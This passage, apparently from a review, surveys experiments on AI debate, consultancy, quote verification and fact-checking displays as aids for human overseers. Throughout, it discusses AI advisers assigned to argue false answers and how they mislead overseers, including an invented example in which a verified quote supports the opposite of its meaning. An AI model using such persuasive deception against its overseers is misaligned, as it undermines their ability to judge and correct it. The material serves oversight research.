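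Quoting can't explain why overseers did slightly better with GPT-4 consultants than with human ones, since the GPT-4 consultants also quoted less than half as much. The improvement probably came from GPT-4 being bad at lying. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the overseer 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Overseers were more accurate when GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer (87%) than when it was defending the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie gives the overseer a clear signal, whereas an honest consultant can't fully remove the suspicion that it's lying. With GPT-4, debates therefore contained less quoted evidence and consultants lied less skillfully, so overseers' accuracy in the two formats converged.

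It would be unwise to count on models staying bad at arguing for false answers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the GPT-4.5 assistant had little trouble persuading students of them.

Among the human advisers, consultants quoted more than debaters, yet overseers did worse with them. Debate's advantage therefore seems to come from who chooses the evidence, not how much of it there is. In 13 of the 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the overseer had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence without being asked. Michael and colleagues add that a claim the opponent can't refute becomes believable even without a quote, while a consultant has to back up everything. In 11 of the 24 human debates that ended in a wrong judgment, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the available evidence,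 and in nine the overseer had missed a clear argument that the honest debater made.

The four columns are hard to compare because the conditions started at different times. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023, developed the consultancy baseline only in June and added GPT-4 in July. By then the overseers had had months of practice, with the right answer revealed after every session. If practice helped, the true lead of human debate over human consultancy may be larger than ten points, and GPT-4's two scores may be inflated relative to the 84%. The mix of debaters also changed over those months. Overseers differed greatly in skill too, and the best two judged 36 human debates between them without a mistake.

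### Reading both cases before a chat

A full debate changes so much about the overseer's task that it's hard to tell which change helps. Recchia and colleagues tested a much smaller addition to free chat, in which people read one argument for each answer before questioning the model as usual.

They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic. Hardly anyone could be expected to know the answers. The model, GPT-3.5, had been right on exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. For every question, participants went through these steps:

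1. They chose an answer unaided and stated the probability that it was right.
2. Half of them, chosen at random, read a model-written argument for each answer.
3. Everyone chatted freely with GPT-3.5, with buttons to put the original question to it, regenerate a reply or reset the conversation.
4. They revised their answer and their probability.

The chat model's instructions did not include the arguments, so it had no record of having made them. The participants' instructions included the questioning strategies that Bowman and colleagues had collected. Participants typically spent about seven minutes on a question. Both groups could type whatever they liked, so a difference between them can't come from one group having more freedom to ask questions.

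Recchia and colleagues also told a random half of the participants about a £6 bonus for good questioning. Participants would earn it if GPT-3.5's accuracy on 72 similar questions rose by at least ten percentage points when the model imitated their approach. Nobody earned it, and knowing about it made no detectable difference to people's answers. The participant who came closest raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9% with unusually long conversations, which seem to have worked mostly by giving the model more time to reconsider.

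Reading the arguments made people more cautious about the model's answer. Their confidence in it rose by an average of 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for people who had only the chat. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 74% with the first shift and about 83% with the second. People who read the arguments also did better on questions the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

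Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's recorded answer. With 384 answers in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of several points, but a large gain is unlikely.

Recchia and colleagues found no sign that seeing both cases helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They had predicted that the arguments would widen the gap between how far people moved toward right answers and how far they moved toward wrong ones. Instead, the arguments seem to have made people move less toward the model's answers in general. This is useful on the quarter of questions where the model was wrong, but on the rest it mostly lowers people's confidence in an answer they still accept.

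That would also explain why the people who read them had the worse Brier score (0.376 against 0.329). These figures come from the extended version of the paper. The conference version summarizes the experiment briefly and gives the same accuracies but no Brier scores. The scores probably count the squared errors for both answers, because on the ordinary scale a person who claimed 99% confidence every time and was right only 69% of the time would score about 0.30, and it's hard to believe that ordinary participants did worse. The ranking is the same on either scale. Recchia and colleagues warn that the ranking may not hold in other settings, since it depends on the chat-only group deferring confidently to a model that was usually right.

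It is slightly unclear which model wrote the arguments. The extended version names GPT-4 when it introduces the experiment, but its description of the method credits only "the language model", which in the chat was GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 wrote them, part of their effect may come from using a better model.

### Typed questions and finished transcripts

Two later studies compared debate with consultancy among people who already had opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Participants judged whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite. The study also includes climate claims,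 but only language models judged those.

In both the debate and consultancy arms, people recorded an answer, went through three rounds with the AI and answered again. In debates they could type questions to either debater after both had written, and in consultancies they could question the one consultant. Starting accuracy was similar, at 63.2% before debates and 61.4% before consultancies. Accuracy rose to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly to 60.0% with consultancy. Neither the ability to ask questions nor the small difference in starting accuracy can explain this ten-point gap.

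The comparison between debate and consultancy is imperfect because the two groups of overseers were not quite the same. Each arm has 448 sessions, but the averages of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies per participant imply that about 51 people did debates and all 68 did consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for participants with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the smaller figure could be chance. This difference came from consultancy, which made mainstream participants less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups.

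Carro and colleagues used claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. The researchers required each debater to keep to a consistent general position, so the one defending the false answer had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while its opponent could point to Concorde. They wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

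The 507 human judgments are spread over five arms. The two most relevant here are small, with 92 people reading a debate and 80 having a consultancy. Each person judged only one question, so nobody carried over suspicion from an earlier session. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while accuracy in the consultancy arm fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

Here the protocol is confounded with the interface, because people in the debate arm read a finished transcript, while people in the consultancy arm exchanged messages with the model. Jones and colleagues found that conversation made falsehoods far more persuasive than a one-line message did, so the consultant may have had an advantage over the debaters. However, Khan and colleagues saw little difference between consultancies with and without questions. Average hourly pay also differed, at £16.93 for reading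 debates and £11.48 for consultancies, which might have affected how carefully people worked.

Starting accuracy was also ten points lower in the debate arm. With two possible answers, a group that starts at 41.3% is below chance, and its accuracy would rise toward 50% even if some members just guessed again. A fairer comparison separates people who started wrong from those who started right. The last two columns below are calculated from the number of people who changed their answers in each direction.

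| | Overseer's part in the exchange | Accuracy before → after | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | Typed questions | 63.2% → 70.1% | 45% | 15% |
| Consultancy (Rahman and colleagues) | Typed questions | 61.4% → 60.0% | 46% | 31% |
| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | Read a transcript | 41.3% → 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| Consultancy (Carro and colleagues) | Exchanged messages | 51.25% → 48.75% | 41% | 44% |

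In both studies, people who started with the wrong answer were about as likely to correct it after a consultancy as after a debate. A lone consultant talked many people out of a correct answer, while a debate did this much less often. Because the difference is largest among people who started with the correct answer, the low start doesn't explain the result of Carro and colleagues. Separating people by their initial answer doesn't rule out the difference in interactivity as an explanation, so the study by Rahman and colleagues, where overseers typed questions in both arms, is better evidence for debate itself.

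The 16-point gain reported by Carro and colleagues is probably too high. Two other groups in their study also read a debate alone before moving on to a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other group of 105. Across all three groups, a total of 324 people, accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which is too close to guessing in a group that small to show that what they had learned carried over.

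Adding more people after the debate achieved little. The group of 127 then discussed the question in a chat room, usually for a few minutes with one to three others. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence ended 15 points higher than it had been before the debate. Carro and colleagues also formed artificial groups of three from people who had read about the same claim and took a majority vote, which was right 62.5% of the time. That almost exactly matches the rate of about 63% expected from three independent people who are each right 58.6% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the figure to 65.3%.

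All these comparisons use a consultant that is wrong half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants ended up right in about 84% of the consultancies where GPT-4o defended the truth and 37% of those where it didn't. If those rates held, people would be roughly as accurate with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time as they were with debate (70.1%), and a more accurate consultant would do better than debate. The rates might well not hold, because a model that chooses its own answer tends to go wrong on harder questions. Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no published test in which any oversight protocol with human overseers outperformed a frontier model that simply argues for the answer it believes.

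## Verified quotes and search tools

An overseer who can't see the source text can't tell an accurate account of it from an invented one. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is right. Debate studies that hide the text therefore use a quote checker, software that checks whether quoted passages appear in the source. Other studies let overseers do their own research on the open web. Both tools give overseers evidence that doesn't depend only on the model's claims, but they can still reach the wrong answer by verifying claims that are true but don't settle the question.

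### How a quote checker works

The version built by Khan and colleagues works as follows:

1. The debater puts tags around every passage it presents as a quotation.
2. Software strips the punctuation from the quote and the story and turns both into lowercase, a step called normalisation, so that a missing comma doesn't count as a misquotation.
3. The software looks for the quote in the story as one unbroken run of text.
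4. If it finds a match, it labels the quote verified, and otherwise unverified. The overseer's screen highlights verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

The software checks only text that the debater tags, so ordinary quotation marks don't prove that a quote is accurate. Overseers are instructed to trust only verified quotes.

Debaters can usually reveal only a limited amount of the text. Michael and colleagues capped the quoted characters per turn. Khan and colleagues set no separate limit for quotes but kept the whole transcript to 900 words, so even a debate consisting only of quotes would reveal less than a fifth of a 5,000-word story. But a tight limit gives a dishonest debater an excuse for leaving things out.

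Under exact matching, an honest debater who misquotes one word, or joins two passages with an ellipsis, gets a yellow label. Because the software ignores punctuation, it can also verify a sentence that isn't in the story. If the story contains "She would not stop. The engine failed at noon", the quote "She would not stop the engine" passes.

Even a perfect match can mislead. Suppose the question is whether a mechanic called Mara sabotaged her ship, and the story contains this invented passage:

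> "I cut the fuel line," Mara read aloud from the confession they had typed for her. She pushed the page back across the desk, unsigned.

A debater who wants the overseer to think Mara is guilty quotes "I cut the fuel line" from a passage. The software finds the words, and the screen shows them in green. The quote is accurate, but it supports the opposite of what the passage means.

Verification guarantees only that the quoted words appear in the source in that order. The quote may be irrelevant to the question, or the next sentence may reverse its meaning. The source may also be wrong, as when a character in a story lies. Showing a few lines of the story around each quote would expose the trick with Mara's confession, but it wouldn't help if the correction came twenty pages later.

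In a debate, the opponent can quote the rest of the passage, but a dishonest consultant has no opponent. Khan and colleagues reviewed the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment and found that in 74% of them, the overseer had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. To the overseer, an honest consultant who has no contrary evidence looks the same as a dishonest one who is hiding it.

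Researchers have also used quotes to supervise single models outside debates. In *WebGPT* (2021), Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser and save passages to support its answers, so that the people rating those answers didn't have to do all the research themselves. They warned that a capable enough model might pick sources people would find convincing, even if these misrepresented the evidence as a whole. GopherCite, which Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (2022), backed its answers with passages copied word for word from web pages. A genuine quote could still support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan.

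### Static and interactive debates

Khan and colleagues tested verified quotes with 21 human overseers. They chose these overseers from 30 recruits for agreeing with the others' answers and explaining their own well. The overseers earned $35 an hour and saw correct answers only while training on easier questions. In the final test they made 953 judgments on 47 QuALITY questions. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, played every debater and consultant. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the software kept the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive.

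In the static version of debate, the overseer reads a finished transcript of three rounds. In the interactive version, only the first round is ready when the page opens. The overseer types a comment or question that both debaters can see, waits 30 to 60 seconds for the second round, then does the same before the third. Consultancy also has two versions. In the static one, a copy of GPT-4-Turbo questions the consultant, and the human overseer reads the resulting exchange.

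| | Who questions the advisers | Overseer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | 88% |
| Interactive debate | The overseer | 88% |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% (both versions combined) |
| Interactive consultancy | The overseer | 78% (both versions combined) |
| No transcript at all | – | 60% |

Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive version (p = 0.048), though the evidence is stronger for the static one. The 60% baseline without a transcript comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain over it is approximate.

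The surprise is that questioning the debaters made no difference. Khan and colleagues had expected overseers to steer the debate toward whatever they were unsure about. A likely reason is that an overseer who hasn't read the story doesn't know which passage to ask for. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong judgment, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the matter. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes at all, and in 14% it required a large inference from the text. (A debate could have several of these problems.)

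In a survey partway through the project, 13 of the 16 overseers who replied said they relied mostly on the quotes, which were highlighted in green. That seems sensible given a test by Khan and colleagues, though they ran it only with GPT-4-Turbo as the overseer. Accuracy was highest with quotes alone, lower with both quotes and arguments, and lowest with arguments alone, because prose gives the debater defending the wrong answer more room to mislead. They kept the arguments because they are a more natural format for people to read. Jain and colleagues later tried an evidence-only display with human fact-checkers.

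A label also has to change what the overseer believes. The first model overseers in Khan and colleagues' project gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the overseers take the difference into account. They then tested the new instructions by switching labels in finished debates. Accuracy was high when the quotes marked as unverified came from the side arguing for the wrong answer, and low when they came from the side arguing for the right one. An overseer who takes the labels seriously can therefore be misled by the software's mistakes, such as a yellow label on an honest quote with one word wrong.

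### Hidden text and missing skill

Kenton and colleagues object that hiding the text creates the wrong kind of disadvantage. The overseer of a QuALITY debate could answer the question after reading the story, and a single well-chosen quote can supply most of the missing information. People who supervise a far more capable model will probably also be worse than it at reasoning and mathematics. A quote checker won't help someone who can read every line of a proof but can't tell whether it is valid.

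They tested how much this matters with nine sets of two-option questions, using Gemini Pro 1.5 for the debaters and four language models of varying strength as overseers. On questions with a hidden text, debate made three of the four overseers more accurate than they were alone, but giving the overseer the text worked better than debate for all four. When there was no text to hide, the benefit of debate nearly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no reliable gain. The weakest overseer, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, did worse with a debate than alone.

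In earlier trials, Khan and colleagues had also found that Claude 2 answered MMLU questions no better after reading debates between GPT-4 debaters than it did alone. They acknowledge that their overseers differed from the debaters only in access to information, and they expect debates in other fields to need different tools, such as simulators for mathematics.

If the objection is right, an accuracy of 88% on QuALITY says little about whether people could follow an argument that is beyond them.

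The quote-based results would still apply wherever the overseer's problem is unread material. For example, someone checking a model's conclusions about ten thousand pages of company records may be able to understand every page but have time to read only a few. Comparisons between protocols also hold up fairly well, since Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy both with and without a hidden text. But all their overseers were models, so we don't yet know how much a skill gap would weaken the result for people.

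### When a few checks are worse than none

With a quote checker, the debaters choose what the software checks. A small simulation from 2026, with language models in every role, suggests that a handful of checks can do harm even when the overseer chooses them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries. The overseer, either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters, couldn't see the descriptions of these countries but could ask another model whether they supported a particular claim.

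With no checks, the larger overseer chose the wrong side in 1.9% of debates. This error rate rose to 9.4% with two checks and was 5.3% with five. It fell to zero with twenty, but that sample had only 39 debates. The smaller overseer's error rate rose from 18.6% with no checks to 26.1% with two.

Most of the larger model's new mistakes began when the checking model rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one case, the overseer asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether it was disputed, and the checking model replied "no" when it should have replied that the text didn't address this. The smaller model more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then sided with that debater.

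A more careful checking model might prevent many mistakes of the first kind, and people might make the second kind less often. The simulation is better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it would be for human overseers.

### Checking answers on the open web

Recchia and colleagues gave people far more freedom to check in their second experiment. They recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered law, surgery and Lojban, much as in their chat experiment. For each one, participants went through these steps:

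1. They gave a probability for each answer.
2. They read a long answer by GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, which was right on 75% of the questions. The instructions described these answers as correct most of the time, but not always.
3. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also read a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.
4. Everyone updated their probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final probability.

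The guidance didn't help. Recchia and colleagues recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

| | With guidance | Without guidance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 106 participants | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, first wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Accuracy, second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
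| Shift toward the correct answer, all participants | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |
| Shift toward the correct answer, first wave | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.018 |
| Shift toward the correct answer, second wave | 1.15 | 1.13 | 0.87 |

*Shifts are in log-odds, from the first probability to the last.*

Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. In the first wave, the guidance made people slightly worse. The harm disappeared in the second wave, which offered $15 for each correct answer and explicitly allowed longer research, although a small effect could easily go undetected in a group of 39. A planned analysis that allowed for differences between people and between questions did find a smaller shift with guidance across both waves, by 0.16 in log-odds (p = 0.010).

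The guidance was part of the problem. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. One item was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's list of six questions usefully began with the meanings of those two words, but two of the questions were about parts of the sentence that were identical in both options, so looking them up couldn't show which was better.

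### How searching can strengthen a wrong belief

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how far people shifted in total, from before they read the answer to after the search. Without guidance, they shifted toward the model's answer by 0.72 more when it was right than when it was wrong. Their average shift toward the correct answer was 1.17, and the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so they must have shifted about 2.0 toward its right answers and 1.25 toward its wrong ones. The same calculation for the group with guidance gives about 1.75 and 1.25. The guidance therefore seems to have made people more doubtful of right answers but not of wrong ones.

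Some of this trust in wrong answers was reasonable. Someone who starts at 50% and knows only that the model is right three times in four should move by 1.10 in log-odds, to 75%. The shift of 1.25 after 20 minutes of research would take them to about 78%, so people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the model's track record alone would justify.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. They suggest that participants became more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. Most claims in a wrong answer can be true, so a search will turn up plenty of support.

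Suppose an answer makes five claims. If the answer is right, all five are true, and if it's wrong, exactly one is false. An overseer who gives the answer a 75% chance of being right checks four of the claims at random and finds them all true. A wrong answer would pass this test only one time in five, so the odds that the answer is right rise from 3:1 to 15:1, or about 94%. But if the overseer checks the four claims that are easiest to look up, and any error would be in the fifth, those four would be true whether or not the answer is right. The probability should then stay at 75%, but an overseer who doesn't notice the difference will raise it to 94%.

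The experiment doesn't establish that reading GPT-4's answer first caused the misplaced confidence. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been ones where the web is misleading, in which case people who had never seen its answer would have been misled too. Recchia and colleagues had ten people research the questions without any AI answer, outside the randomised comparison. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants who had read GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the model's answers held the best researchers back. Comparing a larger group of this kind with the others on just the questions GPT-4 got wrong would show how much of the misplaced confidence came from reading its answer first.

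## Showing the model's verdict, reasoning or evidence

Recchia and colleagues had people read GPT-4's whole answer before researching a question, and the research mostly strengthened their trust in the answer. An alternative is to show people the evidence the model found without its conclusion. In the most direct test of this idea, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one fact-checking assistant and showed different groups different parts of its output.

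### Five layers of a fact-check

The overseers had to judge whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from its replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each one, and their majority label served as the right answer. The overseers were ordinary online workers, not selected for skill at fact-checking. Both those who had the assistant and those who didn't could research each sentence on the web.

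The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks that people had written. It splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies out the most useful passages, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. Its output has five layers. For a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, they look like this:

- Search results: the queries the assistant typed, with links and a snippet from each page.
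- Evidence: a few passages selected from those snippets and quoted word for word. One gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, and another gives the content of strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 g.
- Reasoning: a short note on each claim that cites the passages and explains why strawberries count as a good source.
- Verdict: "Accurate".
- Confidence: "high (95%)", based on how often the model reaches the same verdict when it repeats the check.

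Because the output always has the same format, the researchers could hide any layer without rewriting the rest. They compared ten separate groups of people. One group had no help, one saw only the search results, and one saw the search results and the evidence. Six groups saw various combinations that included the reasoning, the verdict or the confidence score. The last group saw two full fact-checks without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, similar to a one-turn debate. The assisted screens carried warnings in several places that the information could be misleading.

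### Results on the least certain sentences

The assistant's verdicts were right on 87.7% of all sentences, while unaided people in an earlier wave averaged 75.1%. Letting people decide every sentence would therefore make the results worse. Jain and colleagues instead accepted the model's verdict when its confidence was high and used people's judgments for the rest. This worked best when people judged the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the model was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people.

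The main comparison of displays covers these 280 sentences because they are the ones where a person's judgment would be used. This makes the test unusual, because the assistant is less accurate than the people it is supposed to help.

| What people saw | Overall | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | ≈71% | ≈65% |
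| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | ≈67% | ≈77% | ≈53% |
| Everything except confidence | 69.8% | 86% | ≈45% |
| All five layers | ≈69% | 84% | ≈46% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | ≈69% | ≈58% |

*Average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. Figures marked ≈ are estimates calculated from the published averages and regression results.*

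The accuracy formula from the first section reproduces the overall figure for the evidence display: 60.5% of 79.3%, plus 39.5% of 64.0%, is 73.3%. For the unaided group it gives 67.4%. (The caption of one chart in the paper puts that group at 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, which is the figure that fits.)

Evidence with search results was the only display that helped people when the model was right without hurting them when it was wrong. People who saw everything except the confidence score gained about 15 points when the verdict was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. On sentences where the model was right 60% of the time, those effects nearly cancelled out.

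Showing the verdict alone also helped when it was right, and the harm when it was wrong was not statistically significant. With the confidence score next to the verdict, the harm was significant. Showing a verdict with something that makes it more convincing therefore seems worse than showing the verdict alone, although the study didn't test that difference directly.

Search results alone and the two opposing fact-checks made no detectable difference in either column. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them. This is plausible for the opposing fact-checks, which contained twice as much text as any other display and came from a model that had never been trained to argue both sides. It's less plausible for the search results, because people who saw only those spent longer on each sentence than any other group. They probably read the results but had trouble finding the useful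 parts. The evidence display contains the same search results with the useful parts picked out.

None of the displays was faster than working unaided, and the evidence display was among the slower ones. A study that pays people by the hour would therefore get fewer judgments on the same budget.

### How well the evidence display held up

The advantage of the evidence display over no help (p = 0.023) is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the researchers compared nine displays with the same unaided group. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence display was significantly better than only two of the other displays, the opposing fact-checks and the verdict with confidence.

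The harm from showing a wrong verdict with its reasoning (p < 0.001, with or without the confidence score) is much better established than any gain in accuracy from showing evidence. The study therefore gives stronger grounds for hiding the verdict on uncertain items than for adding evidence.

Jain and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with new groups and offered an extra hour's pay for getting at least 80% of the answers right. Accuracy was 72.4% with the evidence display and 68.9% without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus seemed to make unaided people more careful on sentences the model had misjudged, where their accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%. But people who saw the verdict and the reasoning still did badly on those sentences, with an accuracy of only about 40% implied by the regression results.

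Splitting the results by the model's final verdict is least informative for the evidence display, because the people using it never saw that verdict, which can be wrong even when the evidence is sound. Suppose, as an invented example, that the evidence is sound for half of the sentences the model misjudged and misleading for the other half. If people score 74% on the first half and 54% on the second, they average 64%, slightly above the 61.5% they'd reach alone. The display would seem harmless even though misleading evidence had lowered their accuracy on half the sentences. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that checking every intermediate step would measure this more accurately. For this display, that would mean having experts label the quoted passages as sound or misleading and splitting the results by that label.

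### When a different display does better

Even if the figures in the table are exactly right, whether evidence is the best display depends on how often the model is right about the questions people are given. Showing everything except confidence does about 7 points better than showing evidence when the model is right, and about 19 points worse when it's wrong. The fuller display therefore does better overall once the model is right more than about 74% of the time. The model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and at that rate the same figures would give 81% for the fuller display and 77% for evidence.

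Jain and colleagues did find that some other displays worked better than showing evidence on sentences where the model was more confident. A designer who tested all the displays on the full set of sentences could therefore choose the one that shows the verdict, then find that it did badly on the uncertain sentences people were asked to review.

The researchers tried combining the displays, with evidence for the least certain sentences, a fuller display for the middle range and no human review for the rest, but this didn't improve accuracy. In the middle range, where the fuller displays worked best, the model was more accurate than the people using them, so it made more sense to accept the model's verdict.

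The ranking also changed over time. In a later wave, Jain and colleagues tested four conditions on the full set of sentences and let people from earlier waves take part. On the same 280 uncertain sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and people who saw all five layers scored 70.0%, significantly worse than people with no help (p = 0.004). The researchers attributed the higher unaided score to practice. If so, a display that helps beginners may be useless or harmful to the same people a few months later, and a pilot with new recruits can't show which display experienced overseers should use.

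This also affects the study's headline result. Accuracy on the full set was 87.7% for the model alone, 89.3% when unaided people judged the uncertain sentences by majority vote, and 91.3% when people with the evidence display did so. The two-point gap between the groups may not come from the evidence alone, because they worked at different times. The 89.3% comes from the first wave, and the 91.3% comes from an experiment open to everyone who had taken part before.

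If the second group judged the same 280 sentences, which are 14.6% of the total, an overall figure of 91.3% means that their majority vote was right on about 85% of them. In the first wave, the unaided majority was right on 71.3%. The evidence display had raised individual accuracy by only six points in the main comparison, so it's unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 14. When the later wave compared unaided and evidence-assisted people under similar conditions, the overall figures were 90.3% and 90.5%. Most of the second group's two-point overall gain therefore probably came from more experienced raters and not from the display. The gain from asking people about uncertain sentences, however, appeared in every wave.

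### Retrieved passages and written explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already compared sources with explanations in a smaller experiment. They used 200 claims, half of them true, that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool others. There were five groups of 16 online workers, and each worker judged 20 claims. The model was GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than modern models.

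One group saw only the claims. Another also got the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, nearly 1,900 words per claim. A third read a short explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and the last saw two explanations, one for each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote all the explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

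| What people saw | Overall | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | ≈77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Two opposing explanations | ≈69% | 73% | 56% | – |

*The overall figures marked ≈ are estimates that weight the split figures by the model's 78% accuracy.*

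Si and colleagues recommend reading the paragraphs, even though explanations gave the same accuracy in less than half the time, because wrong explanations misled people. When the explanation was wrong, people were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they didn't seem to notice the errors.

This result is more consistent with Google DeepMind's than the headline figures suggest. Explanations scored 8 points higher than paragraphs when the model was right and 19 points lower when it was wrong, so they do better overall if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, just above that threshold, and the two displays did about equally well. In the DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, the threshold was about 74%. The assistant was well below it on the uncertain sentences,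 at 60.5%, and evidence did better. Groups of 16 are too small to estimate a threshold precisely, but the trade-off looks much the same in both experiments.

Search results helped people far more in the earlier study, where the paragraphs raised accuracy by 14 points. This is probably because the group without help saw only the claim. The unaided raters at Google DeepMind could search the web themselves, so showing raters search results mostly gave them what they could already find.

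Si and colleagues found little sign that placing sources next to an explanation helps people catch its mistakes. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 35% without the source paragraphs and 43% with them. That difference could be due to chance, and 43% is still below the 54% for paragraphs alone. People did spend time on the paragraphs, and most said they had based their judgment on them. In the DeepMind study, everyone who saw the reasoning and the verdict also had the quoted evidence. In both studies, people caught more errors when they had the sources without the conclusion.

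Among people who saw only an explanation, about 41% of successful corrections came from noticing that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 called a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false and then listed facts that supported it. Better models contradict themselves less often, so people can't rely on contradictions to catch errors.

Opposing explanations raised people's accuracy to 56% when the model was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the model was right. People could no longer simply accept the model's verdict and had to decide which explanation was more convincing, which was hard when GPT-3.5 invented facts for the wrong side. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. The supporting explanation repeated this as though Wikipedia confirmed it, while the opposing one correctly ranked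 him fifth. In about 27% of cases, GPT-3.5 failed to argue for its assigned side, so both explanations gave the same answer and the decision was easier. This is another clue that people would be less likely to get from a more capable model.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Neither study shows that explanations must cause over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will skip the check and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

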